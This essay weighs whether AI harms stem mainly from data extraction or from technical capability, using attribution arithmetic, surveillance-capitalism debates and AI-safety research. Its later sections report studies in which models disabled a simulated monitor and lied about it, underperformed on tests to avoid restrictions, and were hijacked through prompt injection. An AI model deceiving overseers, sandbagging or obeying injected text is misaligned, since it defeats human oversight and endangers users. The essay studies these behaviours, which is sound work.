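# Do AI harms come mainly from data extraction or from technical capability?

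## What it means to say that a harm comes from data or from capability

Researchers, regulators and campaigners disagree about where the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) come from. Some trace them to data extraction, in which companies take data about people, or works by people, at scale and on terms those people did not set, and earn money from the result. Others trace them to capability, which means what an AI system can do when it works, whoever directs it. A third group blames companies and public bodies that use unreliable systems without enough care. The answer affects where governments put their effort, since privacy law, limits on powerful models and duties on organisations that use AI are separate projects that face different opponents. But part of the disagreement is about what "from" means. Most harms have several causes, and people mean at least four different things when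 they say that one cause outweighs another.

The following scam is fictional, though criminals have done things close to most parts of it. A phone company loses a file of its customers' names, addresses, tariffs and bank account numbers. A fraudster buys the file and gives it to a language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to write fluently on request. The model drafts a message to each customer that quotes their address and last bill, apologises for a billing error in the tone of a help desk, and asks for a bank transfer to correct it. When a customer replies with doubts, the model answers within seconds. Some customers lose their savings.

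The real cases come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking operator who sold stolen payment-card records and pooled several stolen French datasets into a searchable service. One of those datasets held about 400,000 telecom records with bank identifiers. A year earlier, Anthropic (2025) reported that someone on a Russian-speaking forum had used Claude to profile potential victims. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the profiles included a ranked list of each person's interests, which Claude drew from browsing histories.

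### The causal chain

The customers' losses come at the end of a chain of causes that begins with data collection. A developer gathers text from the web and trains a model on it, which gives the model certain capabilities, such as writing a convincing business letter. In designing the product, the developer decides which requests the model refuses, how many messages one account can generate, and who watches for abuse. Deployment then gives the fraudster access to the product. His decision to send the messages is the proximate cause, meaning the last cause before the harm.

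Data enters this chain twice, first as web text at the start and again near the end, when the fraudster gives the phone company's file to a model that wasn't trained on it. Someone who says "data caused this" may mean either the web text or the file, and the two call for different remedies.

Incentives act at nearly every link in the causal chain. Advertising income rewards firms for collecting and keeping more personal records than their services need, which gives thieves more to steal. Firms also design products to increase engagement, the time and attention that users give a product. Competition to be first to market encourages firms to shorten testing before deployment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, lists this pressure among the institutional obstacles to managing risk. Incentives influence both data collection and capability,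 so blaming them does not by itself settle which matters more.

### How developers train a general-purpose model

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, are trained on broad data and can do many tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides work on these models into six stages.

Developers and data workers first collect examples from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some harmful, private or copyrighted material. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of these examples. A language model typically predicts the next piece of a text, and after each mistake the training program adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections inside it. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

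Post-training makes the resulting base model useful. Developers train it further on selected examples and through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the rewards are based on people's preferences between answers. In mathematics and coding, where a program can check answers, developers can reward correctness directly. Next comes system integration, in which developers add a chat interface, filters and software tools. They then deploy the system, monitor it and update it. Tools can turn a model into an agent, an AI system that takes a series of actions to reach a goal. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars.

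Pre-training still needs a huge amount of other people's text and images. But since January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power when the model is used, and less from larger pre-training runs alone. Developers also use more synthetic (program-generated) data in place of some human labour. So the claim that capability is extracted data in another form probably fits the models of 2023 better than those of 2026.

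### Two senses of "data" and two of "technical"

Data extraction covers two practices that harm different people. The first is taking personal data, which in the scam harmed the phone company's customers. The second is using people's work to train models, which affects the novelists, photographers and programmers whose output goes into the training set, and the workers who label and rate examples. Their complaint is about consent and payment, and it would stand even if the finished model never harmed anyone else. Data minimisation, the rule that an organisation may collect only the data it needs for a stated purpose, might have shrunk the phone company's file but would not have helped novelists, and a licence fee for novelists would not have protected the file.

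The practices sometimes overlap. Web text contains personal details, and people type more of them into chatbots. In 2026 researchers at Cybernews found an open storage folder belonging to 302.ai, a service that gives customers access to many AI models. According to TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files*, the folder held more than 144,000 chat logs, including names, birth dates and postal addresses. Nobody has confirmed that criminals copied the logs, but the logs would be very useful for tailored scams.

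"Technical" harm is similarly ambiguous. In the scam, the model does what its user asks, and the harm comes from misuse, which means a person using an AI system to do harm against its developer's intentions. A chatbot that gives a patient the wrong dose of a medicine is a failure, which means an AI system doing its assigned task wrongly or unreliably. Better engineering can reduce failures while making misuse worse, because a model that makes fewer mistakes gives safer medical advice and also writes more convincing scams. Misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, fits neither category neatly, since such a system may pursue the wrong aim very competently.

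One incident can involve both data and capability. *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks* (2023) sorts documented privacy incidents by how AI's capabilities and, separately, its data requirements created a risk or made an old one worse. This is more careful than assigning each incident a single cause, but it does not give the percentage of harms that come from data or from capability.

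### Four meanings of relative weight

People who do want percentages have four quantities to choose from, and the choice can reverse the ranking.

In the simplest sense, AI harms come mainly from data or from capability if most recorded incidents do. An incident is a reported event in which an AI system is implicated in harm or near harm, and an analyst can sort a register of incidents by cause and count them. The count depends on the register's rule for including incidents. For example, the AI incidents monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, includes *Generative AI Drives Surge in Sophisticated Phishing Attacks Worldwide* (2025) because AI systems helped to generate the deceptive messages. Such messages may rely on leaked address lists, but the lists play no part in the reason for including the entry. A register of data breaches would include the same crime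 because of the leaked addresses, regardless of whether AI was used.

Severity-weighted expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that a register holds 100 incidents of one unit of harm each, 70 from data and 30 from capability. Suppose there is also a 2% chance this year of an attack, made possible by capability, that would do 5,000 units of harm. That adds 100 expected units to capability's total, making it 130 against 70 for data, although the register is unchanged. In much of the dispute, one side counts harms that have happened while the other also includes harms it expects. The evidence for expected harms comes partly from modelling, laboratory studies and theory, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges.

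Counterfactual reduction is how much harm would disappear if someone removed one cause, such as the leak or the model, and left the rest in place.

A policy can prevent only some of the harm that a cause produces, because a real rule removes only part of the cause and people adapt to it. In health research, *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* makes the same distinction between the hospital days that smoking causes in Canada and those that particular interventions could avoid.

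### The scam in numbers

Invented numbers for the scam make counterfactual reduction concrete. The table gives the harm in each of four worlds.

| | No leaked records | Leaked records |
|---|---|---|
| **No language model** | 0 | 10 |
| **Language model** | 20 | 100 |

With the records alone, fraudsters write to victims by hand or fill in a template, and do 10 units of harm. With the model alone, they send fluent messages with no details about the recipient, and do 20. With both, they do 100. Even crude messages that rely on records can reach many people. IBM's *Oh non! Spear phishing campaign targets users in France* describes a bulk campaign with more than 160,000 victims and attributes its effectiveness to leaked personal data. Researchers have begun to measure some of these differences. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024)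 compares personalised AI-written emails with arbitrary phishing emails and with emails written by human experts, and *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) evaluates personalised pretexts in phishing messages generated by language models.

With both causes present, the harm is 100. Removing only the leaked records lowers it to 20, and removing only the model lowers it to 10. An advocate of privacy law can therefore truthfully attribute 80% of the harm to leaks, and an advocate of model restrictions can attribute 90% to capability, even though these shares add up to 170%.

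Each advocate's arithmetic is correct, because most of the harm needs both causes. Removing either one would prevent that harm, so each advocate counts it. Epidemiologists see this constantly. When smoking, inactivity and poor diet all contribute to a heart attack, researchers attribute it to each of them. According to the same tobacco study, this is why the fractions for several risk factors can add up to more than 100%.

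There is a standard way to force the shares back to 100. Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician, introduced it in 1951 for dividing a joint gain among people who produced it together. The method adds the causes one at a time, records how much the harm rises at each step, and averages over every possible order. For the scam there are two orders:

- Records, then model: the records add 10 and the model adds 90.
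- Model, then records: the model adds 20 and the records add 80.

The average for the records is (10 + 80) / 2 = 45, and for the model (90 + 20) / 2 = 55. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, apply the same method to risk factors for stroke. With ten factors there are more than three million possible orders, so they average over a random sample.

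The result that capability is slightly more to blame depends partly on a convention. Of the 100 units, 10 need only the records, 20 need only the model, and 70 need both. Shapley's method assigns 35 of those 70 to each cause, but nothing about fraud requires an even split. The geneticist Lewontin's *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, reprinted from 1974) gives the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, one can count each man's bricks, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. The causal pie model, which *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* applies to illness, groups cases by the set of causes that jointly produced them. Grouping the scam's harm this way gives 10 units for the records alone, 20 for the model alone and 70 for both together,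 which is more informative than splitting the 70 evenly.

Averaging also weights every order equally. For cases where the sequence of causes is known, *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* (Mason and Tu, 2008) proposed dividing the total along a stated order instead. If the leak counts first, the records get 10 and the model 90. If the model counts first, it gets 20 and the records 80. Neither sequence is obviously right for a scam, because old leaks came before today's models and new leaks arrive every month.

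A more serious problem is that the calculation treats the causes as independent. Ferguson and colleagues warn that risk factors affect one another. For example, a change in diet lowers blood pressure, so some of the apparent effect of blood pressure is due to diet. Data and capability also affect each other.

Technical capability can cause data leaks. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government and private citizen records* reports that between December 2025 and February 2026 a small group used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies and take 195 million identities, by the security company Gambit Security's count. If half the leaked records in the scam existed only because of thefts like this, removing the model would also remove those records, and the harm would fall to about 5 rather than 10.

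Data also produces capability. Suppose "data" includes the works in the training set, and suppose no developer could have built a model this good from licensed material, which is contested. Without data extraction there would then be no such model, so "capability alone" does 0 units of harm instead of 20. Counting data first now assigns 10 units to data and 90 to capability, and counting capability first assigns 0 to capability and 100 to data. The averages become 55 for data and 45 for capability, so the wider definition of "data" reverses the ranking.

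Policies may succeed only partly. Let *d* be the share of leaked records that fraudsters can still use and *c* the share of the model's help that they can still get. If harm scales in proportion to these shares, it equals 10*d* + 20*c* + 70*dc*, which is 100 when neither is reduced. A data rule that halves *d* cuts harm by 40, while a safeguard that denies fraudsters a tenth of the model's help cuts it by 9. The data rule prevents more than four times as much harm, even though removing the capability completely would prevent more than removing the data completely. If the success rates were swapped, the data rule would cut harm by 8 and the safeguard by 45.

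Lewontin warned against the same mistake in genetics, where people took a trait's heritability, the share of its variation that comes from genes, as a measure of how little a doctor could do about it. Some inherited disorders respond to a simple change of environment. Similarly, we can't tell from 90 or 55 whether a safeguard on models would work. Timing also matters because the theft of a file can't be undone, and developers can't recall an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, after its release. For records and models already in circulation, *d* and *c* both start near 1, and new rules lower them slowly.

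## The view that harm comes from data extraction and the business model

People who trace AI's harms to data extraction usually blame the surveillance business model, which earns money by collecting personal data and using or selling the predictions made from it, chiefly for advertising. They argue that it explains both why a phone company keeps customer files that can be stolen and used in scams, and why other companies build the kinds of AI they do. The business model rewards firms for gathering more data than they need, and then for building systems that can use it. If they are right, capability is mostly a product of the business model, and a government that regulates only capability leaves the cause in place.

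### Behavioural surplus

The best-known version of the argument is a history of Google by Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School. In *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, she describes how Google at first used its search logs only to improve its search engine. Users got the whole value of their data back as better results, which left Google nothing to sell. After the dot-com crash of 2001, its investors wanted revenue, and Google began using the logs to match advertisements to searches. Zuboff calls the data a company holds beyond what it needs to improve its service behavioural surplus. She credits this surplus with the rise in Google's revenue from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004.

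The customers in this business are advertisers, who buy predictions of what people will do, based on users' data. Zuboff argues that competition pushes firms to improve these predictions by collecting more data, and more kinds of it, so collection spreads from searches to homes, cars and bodies, and from purchases to voices and moods. She argues that firms eventually try to shape behaviour too, because influencing what people do is the surest way to predict it. Her examples include systems that shut down a driver's engine when an insurance payment is late, and the game Pokémon Go, which led players to restaurants and shops that had paid to take part.

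Zuboff clearly treats the business model as the main cause, calling technology the puppet and the economic logic the puppet master. When the public learned in 2009 that Google kept search histories indefinitely, Eric Schmidt, who ran the company, said that search engines do retain such information for some time. Zuboff replies that the business model requires this retention and that search engines could work without it. In the terms of the scam table, she is making a claim about counterfactual reduction, that most of the harm would go if the business model were removed and the computers kept.

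### From collection to prices and targets

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, applies the argument to AI in *Two AI Truths and a Lie* (2024). He predicts that companies will take all the data they can, that people will get used to it, and that companies will claim to be doing it for the public's benefit. The claim of public benefit is the lie in his title.

His evidence for over-collection includes a Consumer Reports study, which found that in some cases nearly 48,000 companies had sent data about a single user to Facebook. He argues that most of the data companies collect isn't essential to the service they provide. For years they stored it in case it proved valuable, and AI now gives them a way to use it.

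Companies can infer sensitive facts from ordinary records, so someone who refuses to disclose a pregnancy or a debt may already have revealed it through their shopping history. Hartzog says that phones largely aren't listening to conversations, because companies already hold enough data to guess what people want. Many people have concluded otherwise after talking about a holiday and seeing an advertisement for it soon afterwards.

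Companies can use these inferences to choose advertisements, score people as risks, or set prices. An essay in Jump Cut on Zuboff's book mentions a car-insurance programme that adjusts the premium continuously while the customer drives. Setting a person's price using data about them is called surveillance pricing, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has studied it. In January 2025 its staff published preliminary findings from documents it had ordered pricing-software firms and consultants to hand over. The firms had worked with at least 250 clients, from grocers to clothing shops. Their tools could draw on a shopper's location, browsing history, mouse movements and abandoned shopping baskets.

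The FTC findings show that such pricing tools exist and what data they use, but not how many people paid more, or how much more. The staff illustrated the practice with hypothetical shoppers, such as a new parent whose search results put expensive baby thermometers first. Some of this pricing needs very little AI, since a shop can use a simple rule to charge more in one postcode. That supports the data-first view, because limiting advanced models would not stop this harm.

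### Clearview AI

Clearview AI is probably the best example for the view. The American company copied billions of photographs from websites and social media, converted each face into a numerical code, and sold police a tool that matches a new photograph against the collection. In September 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined it €30.5 million for building the database without a legal basis. Clearview replied that it had no place of business in the European Union and that the decision was unlawful. Britain's regulator had fined the company about £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal overturned that fine in 2023 because it thought the regulator lacked jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal largely sided with the regulator in 2025.

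In these cases the regulators objected to the collection itself. The software worked as Clearview intended, and the finding of a violation did not depend on anyone misusing it. The people in the photographs had put them online for friends or employers, on terms that did not cover police searches.

Like most of the harm in the scam table, the harm in this case needed both data extraction and technical capability. Many of those photographs had been public for years, but strangers could use them to identify people only once face-matching software became accurate. Hartzog points out that Google kept facial recognition out of its services because it feared the tool's dangers, and that Clearview and a rival, PimEyes, went ahead anyway. He concludes that voluntary restraint fails wherever someone else can make money. Someone who sees capability as the main source of harm could take the same history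 as a reason to restrict the face-matching software.

### Military targeting

Proponents of this view see the gravest risks from personal data in its military use. Heidy Khlaif, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker made this argument in 2024 for the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the technology industry. Whittaker co-founded the institute and is president of the messaging app Signal. The three say that policymakers worry about AI helping someone to build a chemical or biological weapon, but neglect how armies already use it to gather intelligence, watch people and select targets. Commercial general-purpose models learn from text that includes personal information, and nobody has a reliable way to stop that information from contributing to surveillance and targeting. An adversary can use the same models. The three conclude that governments may need to keep military systems,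 and personal data, separate from commercial models.

This argument links data extraction to deaths, whereas people who blame data extraction usually talk about privacy and leave deaths to the other side. It is hard to show that private people's data in a commercial training set changed a decision to strike. An army has its own intercepts, drone footage and informants, which may matter far more, and limits on commercial training data would not affect them.

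### How profit leads to control of AI

Zuboff and Hartzog both explain why the cycle continues. Profits pay for more sensors and free services, which bring in more data. People could refuse, but that is hard work. Zuboff cites two University of London scholars who calculated that the buyer of one Google Nest thermostat would need to review nearly a thousand contracts for the devices and apps that connect to it. She therefore argues that companies have taken over the right to decide what stays private, and she objects to the usual complaint that privacy is disappearing. Hartzog adds that people protest each new intrusion and then accept the next one more easily, so consent rules don't protect against gradual change. He wants lawmakers to impose duties, design rules, protective default settings and bans on some uses of data.

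The last step in the argument is that the companies that won the advertising era also control AI. Whittaker, in an interview with the AI Now Institute, calls AI in its current form a product of concentrated power. A company needs data, computing power, capital and access to a market to build it. OpenAI partnered with Microsoft because it couldn't train its systems without Microsoft's cloud computers. Rachel Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) quotes Kak and colleagues from AI Now, who say that nearly every start-up and AI laboratory depends on Microsoft, Amazon and Google for computing power and customers. Leach studied six US Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024 and found that the 21 witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. She argues that the industry's accounts of AI made some kinds of regulation look infeasible or even anti-American.

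There is good evidence that control of AI is concentrated, but data extraction does not explain all of it. OpenAI had no advertising business and no store of users' personal data when it began training language models. It had text from the web, which other developers could also scrape, and a partner with a lot of computing power. Microsoft and Amazon earned most of their money from software, cloud services and retail. So the firms that control AI are often the ones with the most computing power and capital, and only some of them got rich by tracking people.

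### Scraping, chat logs and agents

Critics of the business model also apply the argument to chatbots. Leach reports that in 2024 Meta let users opt out of having their data train its Llama models only in the European Union, where the law protects them. Meta had the same technology and commercial interest everywhere, so the difference supports the claim that companies choose the terms on which they collect data and offer users better ones when they have to.

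Chat logs are a kind of record that search engines seldom had, because people explain themselves to a chatbot, often at length. The logs in the 302.ai leak show how much identifying detail they include. Punto Informatico's *I chatbot non sono amici e gli agenti AI sono backdoor*, an account of an interview that Whittaker gave in June 2026, lists agents, chatbots that remember conversations, device scanning and personalised advertising as parts of what she regards as a single system of mass surveillance. Users can switch memory off, but the company decides whether to keep that setting.

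AI agents take data extraction further, because they need access to a person's accounts to do anything. Whittaker's usual example is an agent that books a restaurant. She told a summit in Geneva that it would need the user's calendar, credit card, browser, contacts and messages, according to Observer's *Signal Chief Meredith Whittaker Sounds Alarm On Agentic A.I.’s Privacy Threat* (2025).

Signal uses end-to-end encryption, which scrambles a message so that only the sender and recipient can read it. An agent on the recipient's phone can read the message after the app unscrambles it, so the encryption no longer protects it. The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’* calls this the core of Whittaker's case that agents are incompatible with encrypted messaging. She added at Davos in January 2026 that an attacker who hijacks the agent gets everything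 it can access, according to Bloomberg's *AI Agents ‘Perilous’ for Secure Apps Such as Signal, Whittaker Says* (2026).

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, disagreed with Whittaker on stage in San Francisco in 2026. In the Open to Debate transcript, Whittaker says that hijacking an agent is easy because it treats text it reads as a possible command. She cites an Anthropic experiment in which a browser agent with safeguards still failed to resist such attacks 11% of the time. That rate applies to one model and one set of defences, and better defences may have lowered it, but it is very high for software that can use someone's bank card.

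Chilson answered that agents could improve on the internet's old bargain, in which companies pooled people's data, used it to sell advertising and gave them free services. He said an agent searches a person's data for that person's own purposes, does chores that only people with assistants could once delegate, and reads privacy policies that would bore a person. That day he had used a six-word instruction to have Muse, an agent made by Meta, remove him from five large data brokers, companies that trade in personal records.

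This is a good argument, and it shows that capability can reduce extraction as well as increase it. But Muse turned out to be a poor example. According to International Business Times' *Signal Blocks Screenshots by Default to Stop Siri and Gemini AI Agents*, which relays a Reuters report, Muse had been reading people's Signal messages. On Macs it captured the screen, extracted the text and recreated the conversation in its own app, and on Android phones it read notifications. It once reminded a Meta employee to answer a Signal message from her sister, and an unnamed employee complained internally about "an extreme privacy violation". Meta said that agents need to see and interact with a computer to work for its owner.

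Chilson's reply does not address the employee's sister. The employee had at least given Muse broad permissions when she set it up, but her sister had chosen an encrypted app and given no one permission.

On 20 November 2026 Signal announced that it would restrict screenshots to stop Apple's Siri AI and Google's Gemini from reading messages. Help Net Security's *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages* (2026) reports that Signal admits agents may still read files on the device and that it can't reliably block screenshots on Macs. Signal wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to give every app a documented way to refuse access to AI. It doesn't think confidential computing, which protects data while a computer processes it, is enough, because the AI providers would still decide how much privacy users got, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Signal Moves to Block iOS and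 Android AI Agents From Reading Chats*.

The operating-system makers have not refused outright, and Signal told readers of the same magazine that it was cautiously optimistic about some of them. Realtid's *Signal stänger ute Siri och Gemini* reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had already welcomed Apple's setting for excluding individual apps from Siri AI but found Google's controls hard to understand.

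An agent's access to data becomes extraction only if the provider keeps the data or uses it for its own ends, and much of the alarm is about what providers might do. Antena 3's *Marele pericol al agenților AI din telefoane*, which relays a Politico report, includes a warning from Udbhav Tiwari of Signal that governments could demand the data agents have collected without having to break encryption. In the same report, Meta says it designed Muse to be private from the start. Another version of the Politico story, 24 Chasa's *Агенти с AI дебнат в телефоните, предизвикват опасения за киберсигурността*, mentions fears that companies will reuse agents' data for training or targeted advertising. The Muse episode shows that agents can access the data, but so far there is less evidence that providers reuse it.

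Whittaker herself attributes much of the problem to engineering. In Digital Watch's *Delegated decisions, amplified risks*, she says she objects mainly to how companies have implemented agents, though she also thinks agents are partly a marketing strategy for expensive AI systems that still need paying customers. Technical researchers are working on the same problem. In *Privacy and Security Challenges in AI Agents*, a researcher imagines asking an agent to file the receipts from a conference trip. The agent can see the user's entire email account, and the aim is to make it practise data minimisation.

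### AI that uses no personal data

In 2023 Whittaker told a technology conference that "AI is a surveillance technology" and a way to entrench and expand the surveillance business model. Daniel Castro, who writes for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, objects in *No, AI Is Not a Surveillance Technology* that this is true of only some AI. He says that farmers use AI to predict yields from weather forecasts, factories use it to maintain machines, and programmers use it to write code. None of these uses requires a company to track anybody. He compares AI to binoculars, which both spies and birdwatchers use. He says that definitions of surveillance technology broad enough to include AI would also include printers and email.

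Castro is right about the slogan. A crop model involves no surveillance, and the advertising business doesn't easily explain a faulty factory system. But his examples are weaker than they look. He includes medical images, which are among the most personal kinds of data. Models that generate code and pictures don't need personal records, but they were trained on the work of programmers and artists, so they fall under the other kind of data extraction.

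Castro also says that consumers value free services much more than the data they give up, and the rapid uptake of AI tools seems to support him. But Zuboff cites dozens of surveys since 2008 in which substantial majorities reject these data practices. People can like a service and dislike its terms, particularly if every alternative has the same ones, so the popularity of chatbots isn't conclusive evidence for Castro's claim.

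A defender of the view can make a narrower claim, that the surveillance business model accounts for the harms of AI that sorts, prices and watches people. Castro's objection doesn't defeat this claim, but the claim explains much less about the harms of models that break into computers or get a sum wrong.

### Prediction, monopoly and capitalism

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and activist, shares Zuboff's alarm but thinks she accepts the industry's own marketing claims. In a summary of *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* reproduced by Boing Boing (2020), he argues that the danger comes from the monopoly power of large technology firms, not from AI that can brainwash people. On the podcast Big Tech, he said that a company that can show cheerleaders advertisements for cheerleading uniforms has found a good way to reach an audience, but that this doesn't make it a "mind controller".

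Zuboff's evidence for control over behaviour is open to criticism because much of it comes from people in the industry. She quotes the chief data scientist of a drugstore chain, who says his methods can change how people act, even if only five per cent of them. He had every reason to believe in his methods. Changing the behaviour of five per cent of a chain's customers would affect many people, but it falls far short of the automation of human behaviour that she describes elsewhere.

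If Doctorow is right, the data-first view loses its most dramatic claim, mind control, but its concerns about pricing, exposure of personal data and scoring remain. A shop can overcharge a customer after guessing roughly what she will pay, and a leaked file harms people even if every prediction made from it was wrong.

His remedy is also different. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *How can we fight back against surveillance capitalism*, he would break up the largest firms, which he thinks is incompatible with making them spend their monopoly profits on policing themselves. The Consumer Reports study weakens his case, because most of the 48,000 companies it found passing on people's data can't be monopolies. A break-up would probably reduce the firms' political influence more than it reduced data collection.

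Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology, criticizes Zuboff from the left. In *Capitalism's New Clothes* (2019), a review of her book, he credits her with a thorough account of why firms that make their money from advertising extract ever more data, but complains that she doesn't explain how the digital economy as a whole produces value. Without that explanation, he argues, she can't justify treating surveillance capitalism as worse than other kinds of information capitalism. A company that sells subscriptions, for instance, might exploit its workers and customers just as badly. The criticism applies to AI to some extent, because developers earn a lot from subscriptions and business customers. Rules aimed at advertising wouldn't remove a developer's reasons to scrape books and artwork, since an AI model sold by subscription needs them too.

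### Whether frontier models still need extracted data

The newest objection is that data extraction may matter less each year for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. Developers increasingly improve these models through post-training and synthetic data.

In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training a base model with reinforcement learning alone, using problems whose answers a program could check and no human-written examples of reasoning. The model's success rate on a hard mathematics competition for American school pupils rose from about 16% to more than 70%, a gain that did not come from personal data.

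But DeepSeek's base model had already processed 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, before reinforcement learning began. Developers get that much text mainly from the web. Reinforcement learning drew out and strengthened abilities that pre-training had made possible, and no developer has shown that it can skip pre-training.

Synthetic data often depends indirectly on extracted data. About 40% of the training mix for Phi-4, a small model Microsoft released in December 2024, was text written by other models. Those models had learned from human writing, and many of the synthetic passages started from an extract of a web page, book or piece of code. A novelist who objects to unpaid use of her work would probably still object if another model had paraphrased it first.

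Models therefore still depend on people's works, though each new gain in capability depends less on them. Their dependence on personal data is weaker. A model needs an enormous amount of text to learn grammar, facts and programming, but it doesn't need anyone's address. Developers could probably remove most names and private details from the training data without weakening a model much at mathematics, coding or hacking. So the surveillance business model is a poor explanation for these capabilities, even if the claim about unpaid work is correct.

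Developers still want data about how people use their products. In August 2025 Anthropic changed its consumer terms so that it could train on people's chats and coding sessions unless they declined, and it extended storage to five years for those who allowed it. It said the data would help improve skills such as coding and reasoning. A record of someone correcting a model's work is useful in post-training in a way that another scraped web page isn't, and a company needs users to get it.

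## The view that harm comes from capability, misuse and loss of control

Researchers who work on technical AI safety start with skills that the surveillance business model doesn't explain well, such as finding software flaws and advising on laboratory work. They argue that as general-purpose models become more skilled, users can do more harm with them, and the models can do more harm on their own. This argument depends little on whose data trained the model, since a model that learned to break into computers from licensed textbooks would be as dangerous as one that learned from scraped web pages.

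AI models may gain dangerous skills without their developers aiming for them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, thinks the ability to attack computers is increasingly a by-product of general gains in programming and in working without supervision, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If that is right, a developer can't easily build an excellent programming assistant that is bad at hacking.

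### Misuse, malfunction and systemic risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups. Malicious use, or misuse, covers scams, manipulation, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions include ordinary failures, such as invented facts and faulty code, and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Systemic risks come from widespread use and include job losses and damage to people's ability to make their own decisions.

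More capability does not raise all of these risks equally. Better models are more useful to criminals, but ordinary failures usually become rarer as models improve. People may then trust the models with more important work, however.

Job losses are probably the clearest harm from capability, because they can happen even when nobody misuses AI and it works as intended. The same report cites an estimate that AI could affect the tasks in about 60% of jobs in advanced economies. Studies in the United States and Denmark found no link between an occupation's exposure to AI and overall employment, but several others found falling employment among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations. Data extraction is also relevant to some job losses. Demand for freelance writing and translation has fallen, and a translator who loses work to a model trained on other people's translations can object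 both to what the model does and to how the developer built it.

Privacy, bias and copyright are missing from the three groups because the writers limited the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, not because the experts thought these issues less important. The 2025 edition covered all three, but the 2026 edition left broader concerns to other bodies, such as a United Nations scientific panel. The 2026 edition is therefore good evidence about capability risks, but it is not evidence that they outweigh the harms of data extraction.

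### The argument for loss of control

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) summarise the usual argument that advanced AI could be dangerous without a malicious user. As systems become more capable, they become better agents, able to pursue longer-term goals through many steps without supervision. Developers can't specify goals perfectly, so some agents will end up with goals that conflict with human interests. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, so agents with very different goals would tend to accumulate them. Philosophers call this tendency instrumental convergence.

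The step about goals has the best experimental support. In one experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The agent had learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

Researchers have also tested oversight by telling models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated monitoring system and then gave false accounts of what they had done. That instruction weakens the result, since it comes close to telling the model to ignore other rules. But many real users also give agents careless instructions, so the experiment still has some relevance.

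Loss of control would require systems that have sufficient capabilities, tend to use them against human control, and operate in a setting that gives them the access to do so. Experts disagree about all three conditions. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Based on evidence published before December 2025, the report's writers judged that existing systems could not cause loss of control, partly because agents lost track of long tasks and failed to recover from simple errors.

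### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

Developers and governments use dangerous-capability evaluations to find out, before a disaster happens, whether a model could cause serious harm or help someone else cause it.

An evaluation begins with a threat scenario, which specifies who the attacker is, what they want to do and what currently stops them. A novice who wants to make a biological weapon, for example, may be able to read the scientific literature but lack laboratory skills. Evaluators look for steps where lack of skill is the main obstacle, and design tasks that measure whether a model removes that obstacle. They can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, and even publishing some results might breach national security law or weapons treaties, so they often use harmless tasks that need similar skills.

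Testers then try to get the best performance they can out of the model, because a half-hearted test could make a dangerous model look safe. They may give it software tools and a large computing budget, or switch off filters that would block its answers. They also need something to compare the result with, such as the time a human expert takes, or the success of people who have only an internet connection. The improvement people get from using the model is called uplift.

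Finally, the developer compares the results with a threshold, a level of capability at which it has promised to add safeguards. OpenAI's framework, for instance, has a "High" level for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their own thresholds.

Developers often add safeguards when they are unsure whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 had not found definitive evidence that the model had reached the relevant threshold, but the company released it with stronger protections in 2025 because it could not rule out that further tests would. OpenAI gave a similar reason for its precautions on GPT-5's reasoning model. This is sensible when the risk is severe, but it means that new safeguards are not proof that a model can help to make a weapon.

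The tests can also overestimate or underestimate what a model can do. A model may score well because the test questions were in its training data, or badly because the evaluators gave it poor tools or because it produces different output when it detects a test. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual after researchers told them that high scores would restrict their release.

### An attack on a simulated network

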